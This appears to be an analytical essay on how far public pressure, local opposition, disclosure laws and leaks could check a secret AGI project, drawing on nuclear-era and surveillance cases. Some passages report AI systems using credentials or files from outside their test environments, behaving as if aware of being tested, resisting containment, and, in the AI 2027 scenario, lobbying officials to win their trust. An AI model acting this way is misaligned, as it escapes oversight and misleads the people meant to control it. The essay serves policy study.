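Demonstrations have also been small. The largest that Platformer mentions, a march in late February 2026 to the offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, drew up to 500 people by the organisers' own count. The scenario in *AI 2027* has 10,000 people protesting in Washington at the end of that year. *AI 2027* described a public that dislikes AI and has more pressing concerns, which matches the polling, but it seems to have overestimated how many people would march.

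### Data centres

Opposition has been much more effective against data centres, because they need land. A company usually needs zoning approval, electricity and often water to run one, and local officials, who depend on local votes, control some of these. As with Sentinel in 1969, people objected strongly to the site without having a settled view of the technology.

According to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, local opposition blocked $18 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025 and delayed another $46 billion. The second figure is weaker evidence, since a delayed project may still go ahead. Developers also drop plans for their own reasons.

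In October 2025 Microsoft abandoned a data centre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing the community's response. In December the city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a proposed AI data centre after residents objected. In February 2026 about 200 people marched on Virginia's capital to protest against data centres in the state.

Stopping a project in one place has not meant stopping it altogether. Microsoft kept expanding in Mount Pleasant, the village next to Caledonia. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data centre that would have received city water if the land had been annexed. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and redesigned the cooling to need much less water. State regulators approved the project's electricity supply that December, although most residents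 had wanted the project stopped.

Local anger over data centres has also led to a limited response at the White House. In March 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a pledge there to pay for the new electricity generation that their data centres need. Platformer notes that the pledge depends on utilities and states to enforce it and has no penalties for companies that refuse. The pledge addresses complaints about household bills but does not limit what the companies build or train in the data centres.

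If local opposition to data centres became strong enough everywhere, it could slow AI by making computing power scarce. So far it has mostly led developers to move projects or change their terms. It also gives residents no say over the software a data centre runs, and they cannot tell from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or storing photographs.

### What the public can find out

Until recently, nearly everything the public knew about frontier models came from what companies chose to publish. California changed this with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A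 violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

The California law provides the least public disclosure about secret projects, where it is most needed. A company must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model, so it does not have to publish one for a model it keeps for its own use. It must send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state, but these are exempt from public records requests. Companies may also remove material from their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security.

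The same law protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers inside the company. It does not cover someone who takes the same information to a newspaper, as Snowden did and the whistleblower in *AI 2027* does. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect people in every state who report AI dangers.

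Companies publish more than the law requires, including some unflattering results. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Mythos 5.2 model as low. It also disclosed that the model had used credentials or files from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). The model often suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic said made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Outsiders can read these results, but in most cases they rely on the company to have chosen the right tests.

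Anthropic was also more open about the first Mythos model in April than OpenBrain is about Agent-2 in *AI 2027*. It withheld the model from general release but briefed officials and then announced it publicly.

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under California's rules, the public would then get much less information about them.

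In the same story, OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back. Neither company committed to stopping. The report resembles the leak in *AI 2027*, but it conveyed employees' fears without a document to prove them. After less than two weeks, it is too early to tell whether Congress will treat it as seriously as the leak in that scenario.

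### The accord and the three bills

Washington's main response in 2026 relied on voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

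Auditors could matter a great deal because they would see models that the public cannot, but the companies hire them and the accord is not legally binding. There is also little evidence that voters brought the accord about. The White House had seen most Americans turn against AI before an election, which gave it a reason to act, while the companies had a reason to prefer promises to legislation. No internal record yet shows which mattered more. Reagan responded to the nuclear freeze campaign in 1982 by endorsing a weaker resolution that let him keep building weapons, and the accord could serve a similar purpose.

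Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before they release an advanced model, but by itself this would not cover a model that a company only uses internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government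 require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is the only one of these measures that directly addresses the concern of the 64% who think AI is developing too fast.

The bills face well-funded opposition. By March 2026, political committees favouring the AI industry had raised almost $200 million, more than twice as much as groups favouring regulation, and Meta alone planned to spend $65 million on the midterms. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not start until mid-2028.

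## How far the cases apply to a secret AGI project

A secret AGI project might leave the public only a short time to act. The historical cases give some idea of how long a programme can stay hidden and how long Americans take to change it once it is revealed.

### Disclosure and response

| Case | How the public found out | Secret phase | Response time | Main channel | What changed | What continued |
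|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Government announcement after Hiroshima | 41 months | 12 months, to the Atomic Energy Act | Scientists lobbying Congress | Civilians replaced the Army | Bomb production, secrecy |
| Hydrogen bomb | A senator's slip on television | Under 3 months, from the Soviet test | No restriction followed | None that worked | The decision probably came sooner | Development |
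| Nuclear testing | Fallout on a fishing boat | 2 weeks | 56 months to the moratorium, 115 to the treaty | Foreign governments | Atmospheric tests ended | Underground tests |
| Sentinel | Government announcement | None | 15 months, from the site list to the halt | Residents and senators | Sites moved | Interceptors, at one site |
| MX shelters | Government announcement | None | About 24 months | A church, ranchers and western politicians | Shelters cancelled | 50 missiles in old silos |
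| Nuclear freeze | Government announcements | None | 92 months, to the treaty of 1987 | Allied governments and Congress | One class of missiles abolished | Other weapons, testing |
| Phone records | Snowden's leak | 140 months | 24 months, to the USA FREEDOM Act | A sunset clause and a court | Bulk collection ended | Section 702, purchased data |
| Google and Maven | Reports of Google's role | 6 months | 3 months | Employees | Google left | Maven, with Palantir |

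Some of these figures depend on where the count starts and stops. The testing moratorium was voluntary, so on a strict definition only the treaty counts. The freeze campaign had no moment of disclosure, so its figure runs from Randall Forsberg's proposal in April 1980. The hydrogen bomb has no response time because nobody persuaded the government to restrict it. The figures also don't establish cause. Public pressure contributed to the other seven changes, but in several a foreign government, a legal deadline or a technical problem mattered at least as much.

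The median of the seven response times is 24 months, whichever date is used for the testing case. The fastest change, Google's withdrawal, needed the consent of only one company. The two slowest needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which suggests that public pressure would not quickly produce an agreement with China.

### Nine months or three years

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027, and the Oversight Committee makes the decisive choice in October, about nine months later. The public can change that choice only if it learns the essential facts early enough to respond within those nine months.

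| Interval (T) | When the public learns (S) | Time left | Cases fast enough, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Immediately | 9 months | 1 |
| 9 months | Month 6, when OpenBrain announces AGI | 3 months | 1 |
| 9 months | Month 9, when the memo leaks | None | 0 |
| 36 months | Month 9 | 27 months | 5 |
| 36 months | Month 24, if the announcement slips in proportion | 12 months | 2 |
| 36 months | Month 36, if the leak slips in proportion | None | 0 |

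The passive-public assumption holds up well if the interval is nine months. Even if OpenBrain had published everything on the first day, only a change as fast as Google's withdrawal from Maven would have come in time, and that withdrawal did not stop Maven. Congress took 12 months to pass the Atomic Energy Act, even though both sides wanted some kind of law.

If the interval is three years, the result depends on how long the project stays secret. If the public finds out after nine months, 27 months remain, which was enough time in five of the seven cases. But if the project stayed secret for 41 months, as the Manhattan Project did, the three years would end before the public found out.

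A longer interval also provides more ways for public opinion to have an effect. Any two-year period includes a federal general election, and members of Congress can attach conditions to the defence bill that passes almost every year. A nine-month interval can easily fall between elections, as it does in the scenario.

Three years is well within the range that *AI 2027* treats as plausible. The scenario allows for AI progress up to about five times slower or faster than it depicts, which would make the interval anywhere from under two months to almost four years. AI Futures Project's sequel, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not intervene.

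The likely length of the secret phase is harder to judge. In the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep quiet for longer. If he is right about current practice but wrong that AGI leaders will wait longer, the fourth row of the table is the most realistic for a three-year interval.

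### Laws, orders and the speed of AI

Bombs and missiles took years to build, which gave slow institutions time to respond. AI may not give them that time, and Congress has shown little urgency. In June 2026, Hashim expected a federal bill to stall, partly because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*). That September, Common Dreams quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise as saying that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

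AI companies already sell their products to a very large public. Almost no American had heard of an atomic bomb before Hiroshima, but voters already have opinions about AI and members of Congress have drafted bills, even though no one has announced AGI. Some of the public debate and lawmaking that normally follow disclosure have therefore already begun. The argument about secret projects has also reached senior officials. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*.

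Familiarity may also mislead people. Someone who knows AI as a chatbot may imagine that a secret model is just a somewhat better one. In the scenario, most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of progress in May 2027, partly because few of them can use the newest systems. Wide use, then, probably shortens the response time, but it does not shorten the secret phase.

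The executive branch can act much faster than Congress. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not separate citizens from foreigners, so it cut off every customer until the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). Anthropic said in a statement that the order gave no specific details of the security concern (Daring Fireball, *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Later in June, OpenAI limited its newest model to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

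These episodes show that the US government can restrict a frontier model within days. They are poor evidence of public influence, since voters had no part in the decision and could not judge the reasons for it. The government's ability to act quickly helps the public only if the president already shares the public's aims. An executive order that month had also asked companies to give the government an early look at models above a classified threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes a quiet shift of such questions from open politics to national security.

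### What outsiders can detect

Japanese scientists and the dental schools of St. Louis could measure fallout from nuclear tests. A model running on its owner's servers emits nothing comparable, but it needs hardware. In *AI 2027*, officials considering a treaty with China observe that major data centres are hard to miss, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Inspectors could therefore look for large data centres and trace chip sales.

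People in Santa Fe knew about the laboratory at Los Alamos without knowing what it was for, and outsiders could likewise know about a data centre without knowing what it is used for. Outside inspectors can check simple rules more easily than detailed ones. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the 2026 scenario, governments could enforce a complete ban on large-scale AI research through declarations of computing power and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's algorithms. Enforcing a rule about how companies may train their models would require access to the work itself. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced a similar choice, and they banned the nuclear explosions that other countries could detect from a distance.

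Unreleased models also leave some traces. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that such models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

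Outsiders can infer from the proof that Anthropic has something much stronger than what it sells, but Anthropic chose to make that public. The hack is closer to fallout, because it did damage outside the companies that built the models. Even so, outsiders cannot learn from such an incident whether the company has since brought the model under control. In *AI 2027*, the public learns that only from an internal memo.

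### Fewer people who could object

About 4,000 people at Google signed the letter against Maven, but only about 200 OpenBrain employees know what Agent-2 can do. The company can push out dissenters and continue its work because AI systems already do so much of the research. By June 2027, removing every human researcher would slow the work by only half, and each new model makes a threat to resign less effective.

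One person is enough to leak a secret, so a project with fewer staff is less likely to leak. Suppose each insider independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking during the project. The chance of at least one leak among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 98% for 4,000 people and 18% for 200. The one-in-a-thousand figure is arbitrary, and the real chance would vary from person to person. People who have seen alarming evidence are more likely to talk than the average employee, and most workers on the Manhattan Project knew too little to leak its purpose. Still, a company that automates its research needs fewer people, which protects it considerably against leaks.

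The companies have not reached that stage. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees probably have the most influence now, while the companies still need them and before they need security clearances to stay. In *AI 2027*, that period ends around May 2027, two months before OpenBrain announces AGI.

### Customers, investors, rivals and courts

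The War Department controlled the atomic bomb, and its critics could appeal only to officials or Congress. Private companies own today's frontier models, and they depend on more people. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, as some ChatGPT users did after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Investors can ask about risks that might cost them money. Companies can also sue the government, as Anthropic did, and judges then put a lot about the dispute on the public record.

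Most of these channels work poorly for a model that a company keeps to itself. Customers cannot boycott a model that is not for sale, although they can boycott the products that fund it. Investors want revenue as well as safety, and employees at both companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits. Courts need evidence, which in the phone records case came from Snowden's leak. *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes the courts as an important means of enforcing safeguards and predicts that they will work much better if companies have to disclose their research.

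Rival companies are an unusual source of pressure because they understand the technology and gain if the government restrains the leader. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American competitors demand immediate regulation in July 2027 but fail because the President already supports OpenBrain. This suggests that private ownership helps the public most before the government adopts a project as its own. After that, the government can use emergency powers to override the owners, as the President does in the slowdown ending.

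### AI that shapes opinion

Officials have long tried to influence public opinion of their weapons, as Reagan's staff did during the nuclear freeze campaign. A company with a very capable AI model could do far more of this at little cost, and could respond to each person's particular doubts.

*AI 2027* makes a more modest assumption about AI persuasion. Its Agent-5 mostly uses ordinary office politics and lobbying, rather than an ability to talk anyone into anything, and mainly targets the Oversight Committee and senior officials. *AI 2027* says the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that it is safe. In the scenario, by the end of 2027, the few people who warn about Agent-5's growing power have only circumstantial evidence, and the rest of the public ignores them.

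Graham's surveys found stable attitudes, which offers some reassurance about voters, but they didn't test whether those attitudes would hold up against arguments from an AI. The risk to officials is harder to dismiss, because every channel of public influence in the historical cases ended with a person who had to make a decision. If officials come to rely on the AI for advice, public pressure may still reach them but have much less effect. The public would then have to act before officials came to depend on the AI, which shortens T.

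### Harrison's estimates of protest influence

Most historians describe the influence of protest in words such as "decisive" or "marginal", but Harrison (2023) tried to quantify it in *Efficacy of AI Activism*. For each movement, he estimated the probability of an event with the protests and subtracted its probability without them.

| Event | Estimated effect of protests |
|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards a freeze | 20–40 percentage points |
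| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 points |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 points |
| Europe's pause on new genetically modified crops | 30–50 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment in cooling the climate | 30–60 points |

The two estimates for the 1980s fit together reasonably well. If the protests affected the treaties only by changing Reagan's position, their effect on the treaties equals their effect on Reagan multiplied by the amount his change raised the chance of a treaty. The midpoints of Harrison's estimates therefore imply that Reagan's change made the treaties about 33 points likelier (10 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.33), which is consistent with Gorbachev also having had a large influence. A large effect on a president's position can thus become a small effect on the final agreement.

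Harrison's evidence includes a private remark Reagan made to his secretary of state in 1983, that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark connects Reagan's diplomacy to the public argument, but it fits equally well with the view that he had wanted to abolish the weapons all along.

The numbers are weak evidence. Harrison spent only two to four hours researching each case and warned that he might have missed important history. He had no formal method for estimating what would have happened without protests, so the ranges are his own judgement. He also disclosed that he had joined several AI protests, though he tried to limit the effect on his work.

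Harrison revised the original definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, found a flaw in it. It had measured the protests' effect on an event as 100% minus the chance of the event happening without them, which wrongly assumed that any event that followed the protests had been certain to happen. If a treaty had a 40% chance without protests and a 60% chance with them, the correct effect is 20 percentage points, but the original method would give 60.

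Other readers doubted that much could be learned about AI from the cases. Mikhail Samin argued that none of the industries involved could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments had not regarded these technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison answered that German energy companies had stood to gain about €73 billion from running their nuclear plants for longer, and that Reagan's advisers had opposed arms control on security grounds. Michael Dello pointed out that people had used most of these technologies before anyone restricted them, whereas it might be too late to restrict AGI after its first use. Harrison agreed that AGI would have to be restrained before deployment.

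His estimates are more useful as rough statements of belief than as measurements. They do help readers avoid the common mistake of assuming that protesters either caused an outcome or made no difference. A movement that raises the chance of a treaty from 20% to 30% has done something valuable, even though the treaty will probably still fail.

### Programmes missing from the record

Every secret programme in the table eventually became public. Others may have stayed secret, and no comparison can include them. The record therefore makes disclosure look more common than it is, and the known programmes were probably secret for less time than those that remain hidden.

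Fear of the public creates the opposite bias. An official who expects an outcry may never propose a programme, which leaves historians no project or protest to study. Harrison's case of SPICE, another climate experiment, comes close to showing this. Its organisers postponed it on 26 September 2011, partly because they expected opposition from campaign groups and partly because of a conflict of interest over a patent. One of those groups published its open letter later that day. If the organisers had dropped the plan before announcing it, historians would have no case to study.

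A made-up example shows how much these omissions could matter. Suppose a government runs ten secret programmes, five of them become public, and protest changes three of those five. Protest has then changed 60% of the programmes the public knows about, but only 30% of all ten. Suppose also that fear of public opposition kept officials from starting ten more. Public opinion would then have affected 13 of 20 possible programmes, or 65%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the size and direction of the overall bias are unknown.

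Researchers also tend to choose cases with memorable protests. Harrison left out Operation Popeye, a secret American effort to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt North Vietnamese supply routes, because he found no record of large demonstrations against it. The military ran it from 1967 to 1972 and stopped two days after a journalist exposed it. Exposure alone may have ended it, which would make Popeye a faster case than any in the table. Technologies that governments abandoned early are also easy to overlook, because they later seem impractical from the start.

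For AGI, the most worrying omission is the programmes that officials hid because they feared the public. The Manhattan Project's leaders feared Congress, but they hid the money and had no intention of abandoning the bomb. Fear of public opinion restrains a government that cannot keep a secret, but if the government can keep one, fear may only make it more careful.

### The argument over training AGI in secret

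Kokotajlo's essay predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will react in the same way. They will worry about public backlash, competitors and being shut down, so they will hide what they have while using it to build something stronger. A few dozen people will then be responsible for checking whether the AI is trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously, and the White House will be reluctant to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

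Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that those in charge wrongly believe to be safe. If they are right about its safety, they will have unprecedented power over everyone else, and may be tempted to use it to avoid answering for the risks they took. He argues that telling the President would not solve the problem, because a president who has been part of the project from the beginning will regard a whistleblower as a traitor.

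He once believed nearly the opposite, that announcing each milestone would make rivals race harder and that the company willing to take the most risks would win. He now thinks rivals will race as hard as they can in any case, and that the Chinese government will learn most of the secrets by spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project.

Kokotajlo's proposals would keep the model secure but make its abilities public. Companies would publish their best internal test results once a model passed a set threshold. They would let at least ten thousand closely monitored outside researchers study the models they use internally. They would also publish a safety case (a written argument that the system does not endanger the public) and let employees criticise it openly. The same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could point out its mistakes.

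A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, doubted that publicity would give the public real power. The commenter argued that no existing process can faithfully combine the wishes of all humanity, and that the US government would probably take over any attempt to create one. This is a serious objection to letting the public choose an AGI's values, but it matters less for slowing or stopping a project, because people can oppose a project without agreeing on what should replace it. Residents of Reading, Massachusetts, for example, could object to a radar without first agreeing on a nuclear strategy.

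The case for secrecy is mainly that it helps prevent theft and slows competitors. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the owner's safeguards. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese agents copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours. Published research would also help competitors catch up. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence essay by a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, favours openness. But it accepts that the fullest version would destroy much of the companies' intellectual property and eliminate a large part of the United States' lead over China.

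*AI 2040 transparency plan* tries to estimate what secrecy would achieve. It compares three ways of continuing AI research under an agreement between the United States and China:

| Policy | What leaves the research site | Share of new algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports by auditors, and whatever researchers remember | About 47% |
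| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers confined to the site | About 14% |

The writers call these very rough guesses and say they are not security experts. They still prefer total transparency, because they fear bad regulation more than secret rival projects. They admit that transparency has drawbacks. For example, companies might avoid safety research likely to embarrass them.

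One plan would protect the weights by limiting all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. *AI 2027* puts Agent-2's weights at about three terabytes, or three million megabytes. At that speed, a thief who controlled the entire connection would need almost 35 days to copy them. So a project could, in principle, be open about its research and still keep its weights secure. The choice between openness and secrecy is harder for algorithms, because a researcher can memorise an important idea and take it elsewhere.

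The leak about the hydrogen bomb supports part of the case for secrecy, since news of a frightening AI capability could also push a government towards a race. But a company that published both its test results and its safety case would avoid the one-sided disclosure of 1950. Publishing a model's capabilities and the evidence for its safety also helps rivals much less than publishing how to build it. The case for secrecy is therefore strong for model weights, fairly strong for algorithms and weak for evidence about danger.

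Even independent evaluators see much less than these proposals would allow. When METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, its staff had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of it. In one exercise, a single employee knew the details and had to hide them from his manager for three weeks.

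Leading companies and much of the executive branch would probably oppose stronger disclosure rules, as the supplement to *AI 2040* concedes. They would have even more reason to do so once they had a secret to protect. A reporting rule for AGI would therefore probably have to be passed early, as the sunset clause on Section 215 was.
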